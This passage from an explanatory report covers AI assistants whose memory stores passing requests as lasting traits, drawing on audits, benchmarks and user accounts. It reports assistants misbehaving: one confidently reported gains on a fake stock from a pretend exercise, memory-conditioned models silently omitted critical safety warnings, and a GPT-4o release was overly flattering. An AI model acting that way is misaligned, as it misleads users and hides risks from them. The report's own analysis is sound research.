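# Overgeneralized user profiles in AI assistants: when a passing request is stored as a lasting trait

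## What is an overgeneralized user profile?

AI assistants with memory store notes about their users and use them in later conversations. A single note is called a memory entry. The user profile is everything the assistant has stored about a user and can use in a later conversation, whether as separate notes or as a written summary. A profile is overgeneralized when it presents something as lasting or general, but the evidence shows it only for one occasion or purpose.

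In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Das and colleagues (2026) audited 2,050 memory entries from real ChatGPT accounts. In one case, a user had typed "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." The language model that graded the entries marked this one "weakly supported" because the user had never mentioned liking the band.

The user may well like Nirvana, as most people who type that sentence probably do. But the same request could come from an aunt choosing a birthday present for her nephew, someone making a playlist for a nineties party, a guitar teacher whose pupil needs new songs, or a person who is sick of Nirvana and wants something similar. The entry would describe all of them as fans. It leaves out the occasion for the request and records something a person wanted once as a lasting trait, in the present tense and with no end date.

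### How an assistant's memory works

A language model by itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Memory is a separate system that saves text about the user and adds it to the model's input in later conversations. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have it. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark on when assistants should forget, introduces the feature with the example of a user who mentions being vegetarian and can get suitable recipes in a later session without repeating it.

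Products differ in the details, but the same four steps carry a remark from one conversation into an answer in another: writing, merging, retrieving and applying. The life cycle in *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, also has stages for checking, updating, deleting and undoing.

First, a model reads what the user has typed and writes a short statement that seems worth keeping. At this step, a request for bands was recorded as a taste in bands. According to Anthropic's *How does Claude’s memory work?*, Claude writes these statements on its own during the chat, and also when the user tells it to remember something. In the audit, ChatGPT wrote nearly all the entries without any request that the auditors could detect.

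As entries accumulate, many systems then condense them, or whole past chats, into a summary. OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes a background process that does this across many conversations. Suppose the Nirvana user had also once asked how to tune a guitar down a half-step. A summary might then describe the user as a guitarist who loves grunge, which is more than either request showed. Condensing also drops detail, and Ding and colleagues warn that a summary can lose the exact date or name that a later action needs while still scoring well on recall tests.

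When a new message arrives, the system retrieves the stored text that seems relevant. It judges relevance by how well the text matches the message, so it can choose an old summary over newer evidence that matches less closely.

In the last step, applying, the system adds the chosen text to the model's input along with the new question, usually out of the user's sight. In the experiments in *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026), this text was a bullet list under the words "Things you remember about the user from earlier conversations". If the user asks for music to work to, the one stored line about Nirvana may well influence the suggestions.

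After the first step, writing, the system mostly works from the entry rather than the request. If the entry leaves out the nineties party, merging and retrieving cannot restore that detail unless the system returns to the original chat. To find that chat, it needs provenance, a record of where an entry came from and whether the user stated it or the system inferred it.

### Dispositions, states and scope

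A disposition, or trait, is a lasting feature of a person that shows across many situations, such as a taste, a habit, a value or impatience. A state is a passing condition, such as being ill, hurried or short of money. The line between them is not sharp, since being short of money can last a few days or ten years. Dash and colleagues note that personality psychologists often treat states and traits as two ends of a continuum, with a person's goals and usual ways of pursuing them somewhere in the middle.

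A situational request is one that a user makes mainly because of their circumstances at the time, or one they make for somebody else. *Jarvis* (2026), a design for a voice assistant, contrasts "I usually spend forty dollars", a fact about the speaker worth keeping, with "Only sixty tonight", a condition on that night's errand. An assistant that stored sixty dollars as the user's normal budget would mistake a limit on one errand for a habit. The words "usually" and "tonight" make these examples easy to classify, but people often leave such words out, as in the Nirvana request.

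Scope is the range of times, purposes and people for which a stored preference holds. In *What a Memory Preview Cannot Tell You*, Tonni and Shahid (2026) describe someone who buys a desk to fit a temporary workspace. The purchase is useful to know about when the same person wants a matching shelf, but it is less clear whether it should also guide the choice of furniture for a new home. The twenty participants in a small pilot disagreed. Nine wanted the assistant to use the purchase only for the original task, five wanted it used for any task, and six wanted no recommendations based on it. The participants were classmates and friends of the researchers, so the proportions mean little, but the disagreement is a problem for any system that tries to infer the right scope from the purchase alone. Tonni and Shahid also keep one-off choices, explicitly stated preferences and personality traits strictly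 separate, and do not allow a rule by which a choice or a stated preference establishes a trait.

Inferring a disposition from a situational request resembles correspondence bias, the human tendency to infer a matching disposition from behaviour that the situation is enough to explain. For example, a customer might decide that a cashier is a rude person because she was curt at the end of a double shift. She may be rude, but the shift would have made most people curt, so the encounter is poor evidence about her character. Psychologists have studied this tendency in experiments since the 1960s, often under the name "fundamental attribution error", though some distinguish the two. "User likes Nirvana" resembles the customer's conclusion, but this does not establish whether a language model reaches it by a similar process.

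### Four errors that are easy to confuse

Overgeneralization is only one kind of memory error. In *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed eight users of AI companions, which are chatbots used for company or role-play, about what their companions remembered and forgot. The interviews contain four different errors, and each needs a different repair.

The most obvious kind of profile error is an invented entry. One user told an AI companion "That episode does not exist" after it made up a romantic past for a fictional character. Nothing in the earlier conversations supported the claim, and the only fix for such an entry is to delete it.

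An overgeneralized profile entry applies something true about a user too broadly. Another participant, who could be outgoing, described an AI companion that treated them as "introverted" in every situation. Narrowing that entry would be better than deleting it, since it may be partly true.

A stored fact can also become outdated. One AI companion still treated a user's cold from weeks earlier as current. The entry was correct when the companion recorded it, and a date would have been enough to show that it no longer applied.

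Finally, an assistant can apply a true and current fact in the wrong situation. In one role-play, an AI companion dropped the conflict in the middle of a life-or-death scene to soothe a remembered fear of thunder. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on how memory can mislead assistants, includes cases in which a memory that is valid for the user is applied to other people or to a shared decision. In such cases the stored entry can stay as it is, because the fault lies in the assistant's judgement about when to use it.

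Two terms from the research literature do not follow this division. Over-inference means making claims about users that their words do not support, and it covers both invention and overgeneralization. Over-personalization means using stored information, true or false, in an answer where it does not belong. *ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) separates errors in making a memory from errors in using it.

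Overgeneralized entries seem harder to catch than invented ones. Zhang and colleagues built a filter that decides whether an assistant should store a proposed entry. It rejected 57% of the false memories in their test set but only 38% of the over-inferences, which they define as entries with weak or indirect support. The groups are small, at 108 and 55 entries, but the difference makes sense. An invented fact contradicts the conversation or has no basis in it, while an overgeneralized one comes from a real request and looks fine until someone considers what else could explain that request.

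This report covers other memory errors only where they overlap with overgeneralization, which they often do. Zhang and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a user asks for a restaurant for a farewell dinner because a colleague does not eat meat, and the assistant stores "user is strictly vegetarian". Three weeks later the user wants a steakhouse for their own birthday, and the assistant filters out the beef and warns about the diet. To the user, this looks like a preference applied in the wrong place, but the mistake happened earlier, when the assistant stored a request made on someone else's behalf as the user's own trait. Overgeneralization also affects expiry whenever a system records a temporary state as a lasting trait. "User has a cold" goes out of date within a week or two, while "User is often unwell" has no obvious expiry date.

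### What a wrong profile does to later answers

A wrong guess about someone's taste in bands does little harm, but the same four steps also handle preferences about how much a person wants to hear, where a mistake can do serious harm. Cahyono tested five models on 100 everyday decisions about health, money, law, safety and similar matters. Each scenario had a few critical items, which were pieces of information that would change the decision or protect the user. Only the memory of the user changed between conditions. In every model, adding the line "Prefers short, simple answers" raised the share of answers that missed at least one critical item. The increase was largest for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, from 16% to 64%, and smallest for GPT-6 Luna, from 4% to 12%. Between 78% and 96% of the deficient answers gave no sign that anything was missing.

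Shortness alone does not explain the loss. In one scenario, a user with an attached garage asks where to set up a generator out of the rain. With the same stored preference, the same Gemini model kept the warning about distance in a 23-word answer. The problem is better described as one of scope, since someone who once asked for short answers was probably not thinking about carbon monoxide. In the twenty scenarios where the choice depends on the user's own priorities, such as choosing between term and whole life insurance, the stored preference also led Gemini to pick an option without explaining the trade-off in 38% of its answers. With neutral memory, no model did so more than 3% of the time.

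Those users had stated the preference themselves. Cahyono also let the models write their own notes after a chat about something ordinary, like organising a garage or planning a dinner menu, in which the user remarked that they get anxious and are hopeless with numbers and forms. GPT-6 Luna saved "The user gets anxious easily and finds numbers and forms difficult", together with advice to be gentle. This generalises less than the note in the Nirvana case, since the remark was already fairly general, but the note then carried over into unrelated topics. Four of the five models missed critical items more often afterwards, by 5 to 14 percentage points. Part of that increase came from having had an earlier chat at all. Compared with the same chat without the remark, the increase was clear only for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The evidence that inferred traits degrade answers is therefore much weaker than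 the evidence about stated preferences.

A profile can also change how an assistant understands the user. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues tested 15 models on emotional understanding and found that the models interpreted identical scenarios in systematically different ways when the user profile changed. In their opening example, an assistant remembers a woman under stress as either a single mother with two jobs or a wealthy executive.

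Users can check only some of this. ChatGPT offers a summary of what it remembers and may list the sources of a personalized answer below it. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says that the summary can omit details and that the list may not show every factor that shaped a response. ChatGPT may also use remembered details to word its web searches, so an entry can affect what the assistant finds before it starts writing the answer.

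## What mistaken profiles have users reported?

Journalists, developers and other heavy users have published examples of what assistants got wrong about them, and Google has published a list of mistakes it knows Gemini makes. Few of these cases show an assistant treating a single request as a lasting trait. More often, the assistant remembered something true but brought it up where it did not belong, or kept using information that was out of date.

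### Requests and purchases that became tastes

The case closest to the Nirvana entry comes from Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you*, published in July 2025. A reporter once asked ChatGPT for a vegetarian meal plan without lentils, and ChatGPT has since remembered that the reporter does not care for lentils. The reporter presents this as an ordinary example of the memory feature and does not complain about it, and the article's wording suggests that the reporter really does dislike lentils.

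The request alone could not have shown that, just as the request for bands like Nirvana did not show a lasting taste, but ChatGPT seems to have guessed correctly here. Users have no reason to complain about a correct guess, so published complaints leave out overgeneralized entries that happen to be true.

The software developer Simon Willison reported a much longer profile in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025). He used a prompt that another user had shared to make ChatGPT print its summary of his past conversations. One entry began "User is an avid birdwatcher with a particular fondness for pelicans". As evidence, it listed conversations about pelican migration and about spotting wildlife around Half Moon Bay, the Californian town where he lives, along with pelican-themed jokes and fictional pelican scenarios.

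Questions about migration are decent evidence of an interest in birds. Jokes and made-up scenarios are much weaker evidence, since someone can find pelicans funny without being a birdwatcher. Willison reacted mildly, agreeing that ChatGPT had "picked up on the pelican thing" and adding that he had other interests too. He did not deny watching birds, so the entry seems to exaggerate a real interest, with "avid" based partly on jokes and made-up scenarios.

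Another passage in the same summary stated that he had "extensively explored" the carbon footprints of AI, orchestras and electric vehicles. Willison explained that orchestras came up because he had been trying to compare the emissions from training a language model with those from sending a symphony orchestra on tour. The summary treated this point of comparison as a subject he had studied.

Readers can work this out because ChatGPT's summary, unlike "User likes Nirvana", listed some of its evidence and gave rough dates. Willison had worried that an occasional silly chat, such as one in which he asked ChatGPT to pretend to be a Russian walrus, would have an outsized effect on the profile. The summary mentioned the walrus only as an example of the entertaining personas he sometimes requests, and noted that he still expects practical content. He conceded that the model had "quite good taste"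 in what it made of his conversations, but he remained unhappy that ChatGPT added the summary to his chats without his control.

Assistants can also draw conclusions from things a user never typed into a chat. In January 2026 Google launched Personal Intelligence, an optional feature that lets Gemini use a person's Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search data. Venkatachary (2026), in *Building Personal Intelligence*, lists mistaking another person's preferences for the user's own among the feature's known problems. In the example, a user buys heavy-metal tickets as a birthday present for a brother, and Gemini finds the receipt, infers that the user enjoys the music and suggests concerts nearby.

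The tickets are Google's illustration, not a named customer's story, but the company reports seeing this type of confusion in testing. It also mentions household YouTube accounts and research done for a friend. Older recommendation systems make the same mistake. The writer Mike Taylor's Spotify account recommends the soundtrack of *KPop Demon Hunters* because his six-year-old daughter uses the account. An assistant that reads email has many more chances to make this mistake, because a receipt names the buyer but rarely the person the purchase was for.

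In Google's launch post, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026) warns that hundreds of photos of a user at a golf course might lead Gemini to assume that the user loves golf, when the truth is "you don't love golf, but you love your son". This mistake is harder to avoid than one based on a single receipt, where a cautious system could wait for more evidence. Waiting would not help here, since a keen golfer and a devoted parent could both end up with hundreds of photos from the same course.

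Woodward suggests that the user tell Gemini "I don't like golf". That would correct the mistaken preference, but it wouldn't explain why the user spends so many Saturdays around golf. A parent who doesn't want adverts for golf clubs may still want help planning a trip to a junior tournament.

The same post describes an inference that worked. Woodward asked Gemini about tyres for the family minivan, and its suggestions included an all-weather set, with a reference to family road trips to Oklahoma that it had found in his photos. That suggestion was useful as long as the family had made the trips and might make more, whether or not anyone enjoyed the drive. In the golf example, Gemini infers that a person loves an activity when the photos only show the person doing it.

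Some profiles have included judgements about a user's character. Willison (2025) also quoted Mikhail Parakhin on the first memory feature in Microsoft's Bing. The team had planned to let users see and edit their profiles, but people objected when they saw entries such as "Has narcissistic tendencies", and Parakhin recalls that the team "had to hide it". He blamed the trouble on people being "ridiculously sensitive".

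The quotation does not include what any of these users had typed, so it is unclear whether Bing made the entry up or generalised from a few chats in which someone talked mostly about themselves, as people do when asking for help with a job application or a dating profile. The entry may also have been right even if the user denied it, because people are not always good judges of their own vanity. Hiding the profile left users unable to check it for later mistakes.

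### A pretend investment treated as real

In these accounts, the clearest example of an assistant applying information beyond its original context involves a fact about the user rather than a preference. Grush (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time*, recalls a mock exercise with an AI assistant about how he might invest in the stock market. He told the assistant plainly that the exercise was just for fun. Almost six months later, while planning real investments, he asked a related question. The assistant confidently brought up a fake stock he had "invested in" during the exercise and told him how much the stock had gained.

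Grush had invested only within the game. The assistant remembered the purchase but not that it was part of a game, which is overgeneralization in the sense used here, even though the result was not a claim about his character. The assistant may also have invented the reported gain, since Grush does not explain where it came from. He does not name the assistant or reproduce anything it had stored, so it is unclear whether the words "just for fun" were lost when the assistant first saved the exercise or only when it used the old chat to answer.

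This case suggests that users may not prevent such errors by being more explicit. Unlike the person who asked for bands like Nirvana, Grush stated his purpose, and the assistant still treated the investment as real. He caught the mistake easily because people generally know which shares they own. A false claim about his attitude to risk, inferred from the same game, would have been harder to notice.

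Grush had a similar but less serious experience with Gemini. While he was brainstorming a piece of creative writing, Gemini brought up a fictional country from an older, unrelated alternate-history project. This was an error of application, because Gemini put a real detail of one project into another rather than mistaking fiction for fact.

### True details in the wrong conversation

Many of the most irritating cases appear to involve no false entry. Harrison Dupré retells one from the *Wall Street Journal* in *Was This the Moment That AI Psychosis Began?*. While using ChatGPT to plan summer travel, Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer and city council member in Utah, told it that he and his wife were divorcing. Over the following weeks and months, it kept turning unrelated conversations back to his marriage. He recalled telling it that he hadn't meant for it to "opine about my divorce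 at every chance", and said that it "wouldn't let go of it".

Del Rosario mentioned his ongoing divorce because it affected his travel plans, but ChatGPT then treated it as relevant to nearly everything. The published account does not include the stored text, so the memory entry itself may or may not have been at fault. If ChatGPT stored only the fact of the divorce, the entry was sound and the fault lay in how ChatGPT used it. An entry like "User is preoccupied with his divorce" would itself have overgeneralized from one practical remark. Del Rosario's experience would have been much the same in both cases.

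Harrison Dupré takes a lighter story from the *Journal*, about a British immigrant to the United States whom ChatGPT kept sending to British-style pubs against his will. ChatGPT guessed from his nationality that he wanted British pubs. Here too, it is unclear whether it stored the guess as a preference or made it again each time he asked where to go.

Willison's case is better documented. He asked ChatGPT to dress his dog, Cleo, in a pelican costume, using a photo he supplied. The costume was good, but the picture had a large sign in the background reading "Half Moon Bay". When he asked why, ChatGPT replied that the sign matched the setting of the photo and that he had mentioned being in Half Moon Bay before. He told it to drop the sign, and it produced the picture he had wanted. The stored location was correct, so this was over-personalization without an error in the profile.

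The same correct fact, Willison's location, also spoiled one of his experiments. He was testing how well a model could guess where a photograph had been taken, and gave it an ambiguous picture of his own neighbourhood. He then realised that ChatGPT had his location, Half Moon Bay, from earlier chats, so he had to rerun the experiment.

In another case, the user wrote the stored text himself. In *Why I Turned Off ChatGPT's Memory*, Taylor (2026) describes adding a Kanye West quotation about making things "as dope as possible" to his custom instructions, a text box where users tell ChatGPT how to respond. He hoped it would make the answers less generic. ChatGPT then mentioned the quotation in practically every chat, and when it built a collapsible section for a web page, it claimed to have made that as dope as possible. Taylor considered the quotation relevant to interior decoration, less relevant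 to marketing plans and irrelevant to debugging Python code.

He admits that ChatGPT was technically doing what he had asked when it applied his instruction without limits, because he hadn't set any. A human colleague would probably have taken the quotation as a hint about style.

In Taylor's other example, he turned memory back on while writing his article and at first noticed nothing wrong. Then he asked for help with barbecue ribs. The reply had the heading "Hoboken Dinner Upgrade Ideas", after the city he had just moved to, and recommended a corn bread mix from Trader Joe's, a shop he likes. Every personal detail was accurate, but it bothered him that he could not tell whether the advice about the ribs had changed as well. He wondered whether ChatGPT had given him an easier and less authentic recipe, one for a stereotypical busy father in Hoboken, and how many slanted answers he had missed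 in the previous week. He then switched memory off again.

Harrison Dupré's main subject is people whose heavy use of chatbots ended in delusions or obsession, some of whom partly blame the expansion of ChatGPT's memory in April 2025. Chad Nicholls, an entrepreneur and machine learning researcher, had told ChatGPT about the abusive religious community he grew up in and left as a young adult. He is not religious today. He says that during his obsession with the chatbot, which lasted about six months, ChatGPT took on a religious tone and dwelt on painful moments from his youth. "I gave it so much context to grab from," he told Harrison Dupré.

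What Nicholls had disclosed was true of his past, but ChatGPT seems to have treated it as central to who he was now. His account is good evidence of what he went through, but weak evidence of how much memory contributed. Later in April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o so flattering that the company hurried to tone it down, and a very long conversation can develop a theme without any stored profile.

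### Facts and rules that went out of date

The Axios reporter also asked ChatGPT to draw a picture based on what it remembered about them. The person in the picture wore a wedding ring, although the reporter was no longer married. The ring most likely came from an old entry about a spouse, which was correct when ChatGPT stored it. But the article does not show such an entry, and an image generator might well add a ring to a picture of an adult without being told to.

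Venkatachary gives a similar example, in which Gemini suggests an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has left. In another, Gemini recommends the next book in a series because the user bought the first one, and misses that the user returned it a day later. Gemini relies on an outdated order confirmation, but even keeping the first book would not show that the user wanted the sequel. Venkatachary also lists corrections that Gemini overlooks, as when a user mentions not usually eating steak and gets a steakhouse recommendation a week later.

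A stored rule can become outdated without the user noticing. In *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, Illingworth (2026) describes telling an AI tool that collects research for him to bring him only peer-reviewed work. He recalls writing the rule in "the kind of mood where restricting myself felt like rigour". Since then, much of the most useful material on AI and education has come out as preprints and white papers from AI companies. For months the tool removed all of it before he saw it.

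This case involves some overgeneralization, since Illingworth himself turned a passing mood into a standing rule. But he meant the rule when he wrote it, and it did serious damage only because his field changed, so the main problem is that the rule became outdated. The tool never reported an error because it was following his instructions. The only sign of trouble was that colleagues kept emailing him papers the tool should have found first, which he took for a long time as evidence that he was well connected.

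### Which mistakes users notice

The Berkman Klein Center's *Your Chatbot has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing* (2026) describes a hypothetical case that would leave even less evidence than Illingworth had in his colleagues' emails. Josh Joseph, chief AI scientist at the Harvard research centre, imagines a user who mentions being stressed about money during a conversation about something else. Weeks later, the user asks for career advice, and the chatbot steers them towards higher-paying jobs and away from roles that might suit them better.

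This is the most worrying form of the error, because the chatbot has mistaken what may have been one bad month for a lasting priority. The advice would also look sensible, since most people would like to earn more. The user could not report the error publicly because, as Joseph points out, they would never learn why the advice felt off if the chatbot did not indicate which memories it had used.

The published cases are therefore the ones with a conspicuous error, such as a sign behind a dog or a stock that never existed. They show that these errors happen in products from more than one company. The effects on users ranged from the Hoboken ribs, which Taylor found "disconcerting and mildly annoying", to Del Rosario's months of unwanted talk about his marriage. The philosopher Lucy Osler, whom Harrison Dupré quotes from the *Journal*, is concerned about a slower effect. She said that heavily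 personalized chatbots "can box you in", and she thinks they could confirm the stories people already tell about themselves and make those stories seem more real.

We can't tell from these stories how common such errors are, because nobody knows how many entries the same assistants stored correctly for the same people. The people reporting them are also unusual. Willison writes that he tries "a lot of stupid things with these models", which gives a memory system many odd requests to misinterpret. A user who asks for recipes and help with emails might have a more accurate profile, or might have just as many errors and never check.

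Good outcomes are just as hard to count. Christina Wadsworth Kaplan, who led personalization at OpenAI, told Axios that she had asked ChatGPT which vaccinations she needed for a trip. A nurse had suggested four. ChatGPT suggested a fifth based on lab results Kaplan had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed it was a good idea. Like people who write articles about switching memory off, Kaplan had an obvious interest in telling her story.

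The accounts also include little of the stored text, which is a more serious gap for explaining how requests become traits. Only Willison published a profile at any length, and even his was a lightly edited copy of what ChatGPT printed when he asked for it. The other users inferred the cause from the assistant's answers. A user whose assistant keeps recommending British pubs cannot tell whether the stored entry is wrong or the assistant is misapplying a correct one. Finding out requires comparing the stored text with the conversation it came from, as Dash and colleagues did in their audit.

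## How does a one-off request become a lasting trait?

Suppose someone types "Find me the cheapest dinners for this month, I'm between jobs". Six months later they have a new job, but their profile still contains the line "User is budget-conscious". The person did want to save money, but the line omits that the request was for one month of dinners and was made because they were between jobs.

The example request and what happens to it are invented, but company documents, outside analyses and experiments on memory systems show how each change could happen, with stronger evidence for some changes than others. OpenAI has explained what ChatGPT's memory should keep and, in outline, how it merges chats. Outsiders reported the exact format of the entries after getting ChatGPT to print them. The last stage, in which a profile helps produce evidence that supports it, is mostly an inference from how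 the other stages connect.

### What the system writes down

At the writing step, a model decides whether the request contains anything worth keeping. Under OpenAI's policy, as Dash and colleagues summarise it, ChatGPT is allowed to store information that will be useful across conversations, such as preferences and recurring tasks, but not short-lived facts, trivia or overly personal details unless the user asks. Dejan's *GPT-5 System Prompt*, an unofficial copy of that model's instructions, similarly states that stored information should be useful in future conversations and "valid for a long time".

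By that standard, the model should not store the dinner request at all, because a month is not a long time. But a model can also pass the test by changing "User wants cheap dinners this month" to "User prefers inexpensive meals," which sounds permanent. A rule meant to keep passing requests out could therefore encourage a model to omit the time limit.

The rule about personal details could have a similar effect. Being out of work is both personal and temporary, so the policy gives two reasons to omit it. Neither reason applies to the interest in cheap food, so the profile could keep that interest without the unemployment that explains it. Both effects are inferences from the rules, and OpenAI does not describe either.

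Passing requests are hard to distinguish from lasting traits. *MemBubble* (2026), a benchmark on how memory affects the variety of a model's answers, illustrates this in its prompt for extracting memories from real conversations. The prompt forbids storing one-off task requests or a user's "transient state at that moment", but allows storing the user's occupation, stated constraints, and well-grounded implicit traits. Every entry must be supported by a verbatim quote.

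The dinner request fits both lists. Finding dinners is a one-off task, but keeping them cheap is a constraint. Being between jobs is temporary, but it is also how the person would answer a question about their occupation. The quotation rule would not resolve this, because "the cheapest dinners" is a real quote that appears to support "User is budget-conscious".

OpenAI's guide for developers who build their own assistants separates notes for the current session, such as "I want a window seat this time", from global notes, according to heriver's *State Management with Long-Term Memory Notes using OpenAI Agents SDK*, a summary of the guide. "For this month" is as clear a signal as "this time", so a system that looked for such phrases could catch the dinner request. The guide does not show that ChatGPT itself works this way.

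The wording of an entry can also make a passing request look like a lasting trait. Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You* (2025), an outside analysis, shows saved memories as a list of dated statements, such as "The user likes ice cream and cookies," written in the present tense that English uses for habits. "User asked for cheap dinners in March" would be about as short and would stay true, but it seems less useful for personalizing an answer. The date on each entry helps a little, but it shows when ChatGPT wrote the entry, not how long the preference was supposed to last. This printed list is also imperfect evidence, because ChatGPT sometimes mixed in lines from other parts of the profile while printing it.

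Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *HabitusMem* that assistants store a disposition confirmed by many interactions in the same form as an incidental observation, so they cannot tell which deserves more weight. For example, the entry "User prefers inexpensive meals" looks the same after one request as after twenty.

The closest parallel from real accounts concerns health. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) used ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to compare what users typed with what ChatGPT saved. Nearly all of the memories were saved without a detected request to do so. Zaman and Hoque conclude that memory turns temporary mentions of symptoms into permanent diagnostic traits. Saving "User has migraines" after a question about a bad week of headaches would be the same kind of change as saving that a user is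 thrifty after a month of cheap dinners.

The study's evidence is better on privacy than on overgeneralization. A language model graded the chats and entries for privacy risk, not for whether an entry claimed more than the user did, and the illustrated example is fictional. Still, ChatGPT was saving health information that, under OpenAI's policy, it should have saved only if users asked.

### From separate notes to one profile

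After the writing step, the invented user's entry might be "User prefers inexpensive meals". It no longer mentions the month or the job search, but it is still limited to food. Merging can remove that limit too.

During the same month, the person also asks for a free photo editor and whether the coach to an interview costs less than the train. A process that summarizes these chats could write "User is budget-conscious". That would be a fair description of the month, but all three requests had the same cause. If the notes no longer mention that cause, the requests look like three independent signs of a thrifty person.

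The amount of merging varies by product and version. OpenAI describes three stages in ChatGPT's memory. Saved memories, which launched in April 2024, were separate notes that ChatGPT wrote during a conversation. OpenAI says this system relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore. The dinner request contains no such cue, so the 2024 system should usually have ignored it.

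That account is hard to reconcile with the audit by Dash and colleagues, in which ChatGPT wrote almost all the entries unprompted. The audit's method may explain part of the difference, because the auditors searched for words such as "remember" and "save", and a user can give a strong cue without them.

Storing memories as separate notes also made it hard to account for changes in a user's life. In an FAQ that the technology site Thurrott quotes, OpenAI gives the example of a profile containing both "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle". Each may have been true when the user said it, but with nothing to connect them, ChatGPT could recommend a long run to an injured user.

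In April 2025 OpenAI added the first version of "dreaming", the background process that builds memory from past chats. It supplemented the saved notes and made it easier to pick up things users mentioned in passing. For the dinner request, this process can draw on the words "between jobs", which a saved note might have omitted. But it can also collect many more passing remarks that no user asked it to keep.

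Willison (2026) explains in *llm-memory*, his collected posts on the subject, that the 2025 version kept a detailed summary of past conversations and inserted it at the start of every new chat. If the summary included a line about money, that line would be present even when the user asked about dinner or Python.

Dreaming V3, a new OpenAI architecture built on the same idea, began rolling out in June 2026. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes a change from a list of separate facts to a prose profile with categories such as work, hobbies and travel. This format may encourage generalization. One odd request about lentils can stand alone in a list, but a paragraph about how someone eats has to connect the facts somehow, and a trait is an easy way to connect them. This is a guess, since OpenAI has not published the instructions behind the profile.

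OpenAI measures memory against three goals: carrying useful context forward, following preferences and constraints, and staying current as time passes. In the company's results, reported by The Decoder, the score for recalling facts rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% with Dreaming V3. The score for following preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%, and that for staying current rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1%.

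Staying current is the goal most relevant to the dinner request, because the request applied only to "this month". In OpenAI's example, an entry changes from "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". That update depends on the date in the entry, and "User is budget-conscious" has no date.

The goal of following preferences could even reward the error. In OpenAI's example, the model does well if it suggests vegetarian meals after a user has said "I'm vegetarian". An assistant that kept suggesting cheap dinners to a "budget-conscious" user would also do well on such a test, unless the test included the new job. The three goals cover how well ChatGPT remembers and uses information, but not whether it should have inferred a preference. Overgeneralized entries could therefore have become rarer or more common while all three scores improved.

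Better recall can also help or hurt. A system that remembers more of the original chat is more likely to keep the job search with the dinners in memory. But if the stored entry already lacks the job search, better recall makes the system bring up that wrong entry more reliably.

Claude's memory originally avoided some of these losses. In September 2025, Claude started each chat without a profile and searched the user's original conversations when needed, according to an analysis by Shlok Khemani that Willison quotes and partly checked. A search for dinners would have found the whole sentence, including the month and the reason.

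But that same week, Anthropic announced a memory summary for business accounts, with a separate memory for each project. Claude now also writes memory entries during chats, so it can lose context then too. Separate project memories would at least keep a trait from a meal-planning project out of a work project.

Google's Gemini, through its Personal Intelligence feature, might conclude from a month of emailed receipts from discount supermarkets that a user is thrifty, even if the user never asked for a cheap dinner.

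Users can also move a finished profile from one company's assistant to another's. In *A Durable Synthesis of You*, Gaertner (2026) recounts Google's March 2026 demonstration of an import tool, in which the user pastes in a memory log described as "a durable synthesis". Anthropic's version, which Willison reproduces, is a prompt asking the old assistant to list its memories with dates and preserve the user's words "verbatim where possible".

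Asking an assistant for the user's own words is sensible, but it may have kept only "User is budget-conscious", in which case the new assistant receives the trait without the conversation behind it. Gaertner also quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who wrote in 2025 that Copilot "remembers not just what you said, but who you are". A company with that goal has a reason to store traits as well as requests.

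### What compression leaves out

Every stage so far replaces a longer text with a shorter one. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) uses a result from information theory, the data processing inequality, to describe the limit on this. Let X be the original chat, Z the stored text that a system makes from it, and A the answer to a later question about the user. Then:

I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; X)

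Here I(A; Z) is the mutual information between A and Z, which measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about A. The stored text can never be more informative about the answer than the chat was. Suppose the question is whether this person still needs cheap dinners in October. The chat helps a good deal because it mentions one month and a job search. "User is budget-conscious" helps much less and suggests the wrong answer.

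The inequality allows for harmless compression, since a short note could keep everything that later turns out to matter. But the system has to choose what to keep before it knows the later questions. The words "this month" add almost nothing to a recipe search in March but become important in October, by which time the system may have dropped them.

Experiments suggest that qualifications are especially easy to lose. *FACTWASH* (2026) calls a rewrite "factwashing" when it keeps a claim but removes the signs that the claim was uncertain or secondhand. In its example, "someone said Alice was promoted this morning" becomes a firm, dated statement that Alice is an administrator. The dinner request changes similarly when a need that depended on circumstances becomes an unconditional preference.

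Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, tested how this happens by having two models compress 60 claims, each with a qualification about its reliability. In one condition, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to fit eight claims and their qualifications into 25 words. When the qualification was a remark in brackets, the model kept both the claim and its qualification 21% of the time, kept the claim as a bare fact 28% of the time, and otherwise dropped the claim. More than half of the surviving claims had therefore lost their qualification. Putting the same information in a labelled field raised the share of claims kept with their qualification to 44% and lowered the share kept as bare facts to 11%.

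Like a remark in brackets, "I'm between jobs" is more likely to be dropped because it comes after the main request and looks optional. But 25 words for eight notes is a very tight limit, and the strongest model kept every qualification in an earlier round with a higher word limit. The claims were also things like unconfirmed reports, not user requests. How far the result applies to ChatGPT depends partly on how much space its profile has, which OpenAI's announcement does not specify.

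*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the choice of what to keep matters more than length. The researchers generated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief about science or medicine, or a norm that could justify an immoral act. They then asked a model a related question. The model saw either the whole conversation or only what one of three commercial memory systems (Mem0, MemOS or Zep) had extracted from it.

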